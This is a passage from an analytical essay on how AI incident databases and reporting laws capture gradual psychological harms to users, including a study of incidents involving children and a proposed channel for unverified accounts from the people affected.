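In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two team members coded each incident for the harm to the child, the harm to society and the main thing that went wrong.

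None of the incidents contains a child's own account, and every report came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Children are an extreme case because they rarely file lawsuits or talk to reporters. But the finding matters for anyone whose experience an adult or an expert might describe in the wrong terms.

The most common kind of harm involved AI depictions of children (475 incidents), mostly sexualised images. Psychological harm came second, with 409 incidents, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Jiao and colleagues still think the databases undercount slow harms such as growing dependency and subtle persuasion, which build up in private and rarely produce an event to report. They cannot measure the undercount because nobody knows how many such cases there were.

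One of their worked examples shows how a slow harm gets into the record. A fourteen-year-old boy formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then killed himself. The researchers classified the harm by its reported outcome, loss of life, and recorded the chatbot's misleadingly human design as the failure. If the boy had instead become gradually more withdrawn, there would probably have been no news story and no record.

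A category in the coding may be empty even if the harm occurred. Jiao and colleagues found no incidents of "anxiety / distress" but 36 of "emotional distress", a separate entry in the same codebook, probably because the two labels overlap. In another 112 incidents, the sources did not contain enough information to say how the child had been harmed.

### The five tests applied

The histories of sexual harassment, coercive control, long COVID and repetitive strain injury suggested five tests for a reporting system. The table applies them to the three databases.

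| Test | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can affected people compare experiences? | **Partly.** Anyone can search for similar incidents or submit one, but needs a published source | **Partly.** Anyone can filter the records, but open submissions were still in development in September 2025 | **Partly.** Anyone can read the records, which curators select |
| Are accounts kept in people's own words? | **Partly.** Editors keep the full text of sources, but most are news articles | **No.** A language model writes the summary from three articles | **Probably not.** None of its 141 records in the child study has the child's own account |
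| Do definitions describe events and not only labels? | **Yes for single events, no for most gradual patterns**, which editors file as "issues" | **Mostly.** The definition includes circumstances and series of events, but only four kinds of harm | **Partly.** It collects controversies as well as incidents |
| Can affected people help to add a category quickly? | **Partly.** Editors can add tags and outside groups can add taxonomies, but affected people have no set role | **Partly.** Analysts have sorted reports into new themes, but from media coverage | **Partly.** It began developing a harm taxonomy in 2023 |
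| Are old records re-read? | **Partly.** Editors fill in old records when the evidence is clear or during a planned audit, and MIT's model re-reads reports | **Partly.** Staff were re-annotating records from before November 2024 | **Partly, by outsiders.** The child study recoded its records |

The scores for AIAAIC are the least certain, because they depend on other people's descriptions of it and not on its own editorial rules.

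Preserving people's own words matters most, and the AIID does comparatively well at this because Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to paraphrase or "improve" a source when they copy it into the archive. A later reader can go back to the full article and notice something that the 500-character description left out. But rereading the articles with a new category in mind will find only the parts of people's stories that journalists chose to include.

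The databases also take their new categories from news reports, which are the wrong source for finding harms that users can't yet describe. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups reports into 14 themes, including child safety and health. These themes can show that newspapers have started to cover a subject, but by then the harm has usually had a name for some time.

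### A trial with companion grief

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and again in February 2026, people described their grief on Reddit. This grief would be a good test case for the databases because expert lists of harms have no direct equivalent. The databases' rules can be used to predict where recording it would be difficult, but only a search can confirm the predictions.

For the AIID, the withdrawal is a specific event involving an identifiable system. Causation is harder to establish because the company took the chatbot away and the chatbot itself did nothing. An editor might also see the withdrawal as a service outage. Atherton and McGregor exclude outages that had no serious consequence, and warn that thousands of complaints do not in themselves prove harm. An editor could reasonably hesitate, even though a permanent withdrawal is not an outage and grief is more than an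 inconvenience. The Reddit study would probably count as an issue because it reports a pattern, not individual cases. The best candidate for an incident would be a news story about one user who became ill after losing the chatbot.

The OECD's software would be more likely to find the story, since it scans the news without waiting for a volunteer. If the models classified a system's withdrawal as its "development, use or malfunction", the record would probably carry the psychological label. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become separate records, so a month of coverage could produce several. AIAAIC collects controversies, so it seems best suited to recording a public protest about a product.

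If MIT's tracker then classified an AIID record of the grief, it would probably choose over-reliance, the nearest category on its list.

Anyone can check these predictions in an afternoon. The search should combine the product's name with "grief" and with alternatives such as "companion", "attachment" and "retired", because whoever wrote the record may have used a different word. The check should also establish when the record was created, not only when the incident happened.

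| What the search finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A record from the same weeks that describes grief | The database can notice a harm that expert lists lack |
| A record from the same weeks under "over-reliance" or a similar label | The event got in, but an existing category hid the harm |
| A record created only after researchers published a study | The database depends on somebody else to notice |
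| No record | Nobody submitted it, or it fell outside the definition |

In the last case, the AIID's public submission queue might show whether a report is still waiting for an editor.

### What companies must report by law

A legal duty to report could reduce the databases' dependence on journalists. So far, few such duties exist, and lawmakers wrote them with large or severe harms in mind.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Does psychological harm count? |
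|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Perhaps, if it amounts to serious harm to health |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Not in an ordinary individual case |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Much the same as in California | Not in an ordinary individual case |

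The European definition of a serious incident is the broadest. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists what it covers: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A delusional episode that led to hospitalization could plausibly count as serious harm to health, depending largely on how the European Commission's guidance and national authorities interpret "health" and "serious". Neil's estrangement from his sister would not qualify even on a generous reading.

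Mengesha and colleagues argue that the definition leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily consider serious. They also point out that reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, while reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Neither has to combine the reports or publish them. Reports of a pattern that spans several countries could therefore be split among several offices, with nobody seeing all of them.

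All three laws place the reporting duty on companies, which can report only what they have noticed, so the duty does not help detect harms that their own feedback signals miss. Affected people have some ways to report harms themselves. In the EU, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, which is hard for someone who cannot yet say what is wrong. California has a public hotline, but it covers only the same narrow class of incidents that developers must report.

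Company filings are one more source, because companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that could matter to them, including risks from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type in 67 per cent of system failures but in only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. Filings are unlikely to reveal harms that nobody can name, because they are meant to cover risks that might cost the company money, and such harms are unlikely to lead to lawsuits.

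### In defence of strict rules

The people who run the AIID accept much of this criticism. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, well-known companies and spectacular events are likely to be overrepresented. They add that the database may miss harms to marginalised groups and harms that look like ordinary administration, and that a lack of records is not evidence that no incidents occurred. The AIID is an archive of documented events, so it would be unfair to fault it for not counting all harm.

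Strict entry rules let readers check an incident against its sources and help developers learn from a failure that has a date and a known system. Looser rules make counting harder, as with the 85 OECD records that were reduced to four cases. Cases in the AIID can also be hard to count. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count its cases of chatbots and self-harm, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two records that described large numbers of users or chatbots, not individual cases.

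A public record could also be unfair to the company it names. An accusation that the company damaged someone's marriage, based on one vague account, could be wrong and hard to withdraw.

There are good reasons to keep vague accounts out of the incident list, but a database could record them separately. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) describe how submissions that did not meet the AIID's definition of an incident piled up in the review queue during the first two years. They call that definition "eventy" because it requires something to have happened. The AIID now has a second class of record, the issue, for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The words "or be detected" could in theory cover an unnamed harm. In practice, editors use the class for vulnerabilities, general concerns and studies of patterns, and they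 still expect a published source.

A third class could hold unverified signals from the people affected. It might work like this:

1. **Anyone can submit an account without a published source.** The form would start with the person's own account, as Neil's second form did.
2. **The accounts stay private and out of the incident count.** The public sees only how many have arrived and what kinds of experience they describe, with no company named.
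3. **A reader looks for accounts that resemble one another.** When, say, five unconnected people describe a similar experience, staff interview some of them and publish a short description of the events.
4. **Other people can respond to that description.** They can write that the same thing happened to them, or that the description gets it wrong. This provides the comparison that all three databases mostly lack.
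5. **Staff re-read the old accounts whenever they add a category.** Accounts that match nothing stay on file for a fixed period.

Drug regulators already accept patients' suspicions without treating them as proof. Wei and Heim list discovering new risks as one use of reporting systems that are open to users and victims.

The work would be manageable at first. The AIID has received roughly 1,000 submissions a year since its launch. If a signals track received as many, and each took ten minutes to read, the first reading would take one person about 170 hours a year, or a little over a month of full-time work. Interviews, privacy and security would take more work, and a television programme about chatbots could bring in a year's worth of accounts overnight.

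A more serious objection is that the track could become another "other" box, which lets an organisation feel it has listened when nobody reads the submissions. Companies could also dismiss everything in it as unverified. To guard against both, the organisers could publish how many accounts they have read, how long people waited for a reply, and how many draft descriptions led to a new category or came to nothing. If no description had led to a new category after two or three years, that would be a reason to close the track or change its staff.

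An organization other than the AIID could run the track. A support group might earn more trust from people in distress, while a regulator would have more power to obtain a company's records. The OECD may be able to act soonest, because it was already developing an open submission process in 2025. That process will follow its common reporting framework, a standard set of fields for describing incidents. People like Neil could use it only if the form let them tell their story before asking them to fill in the fields.
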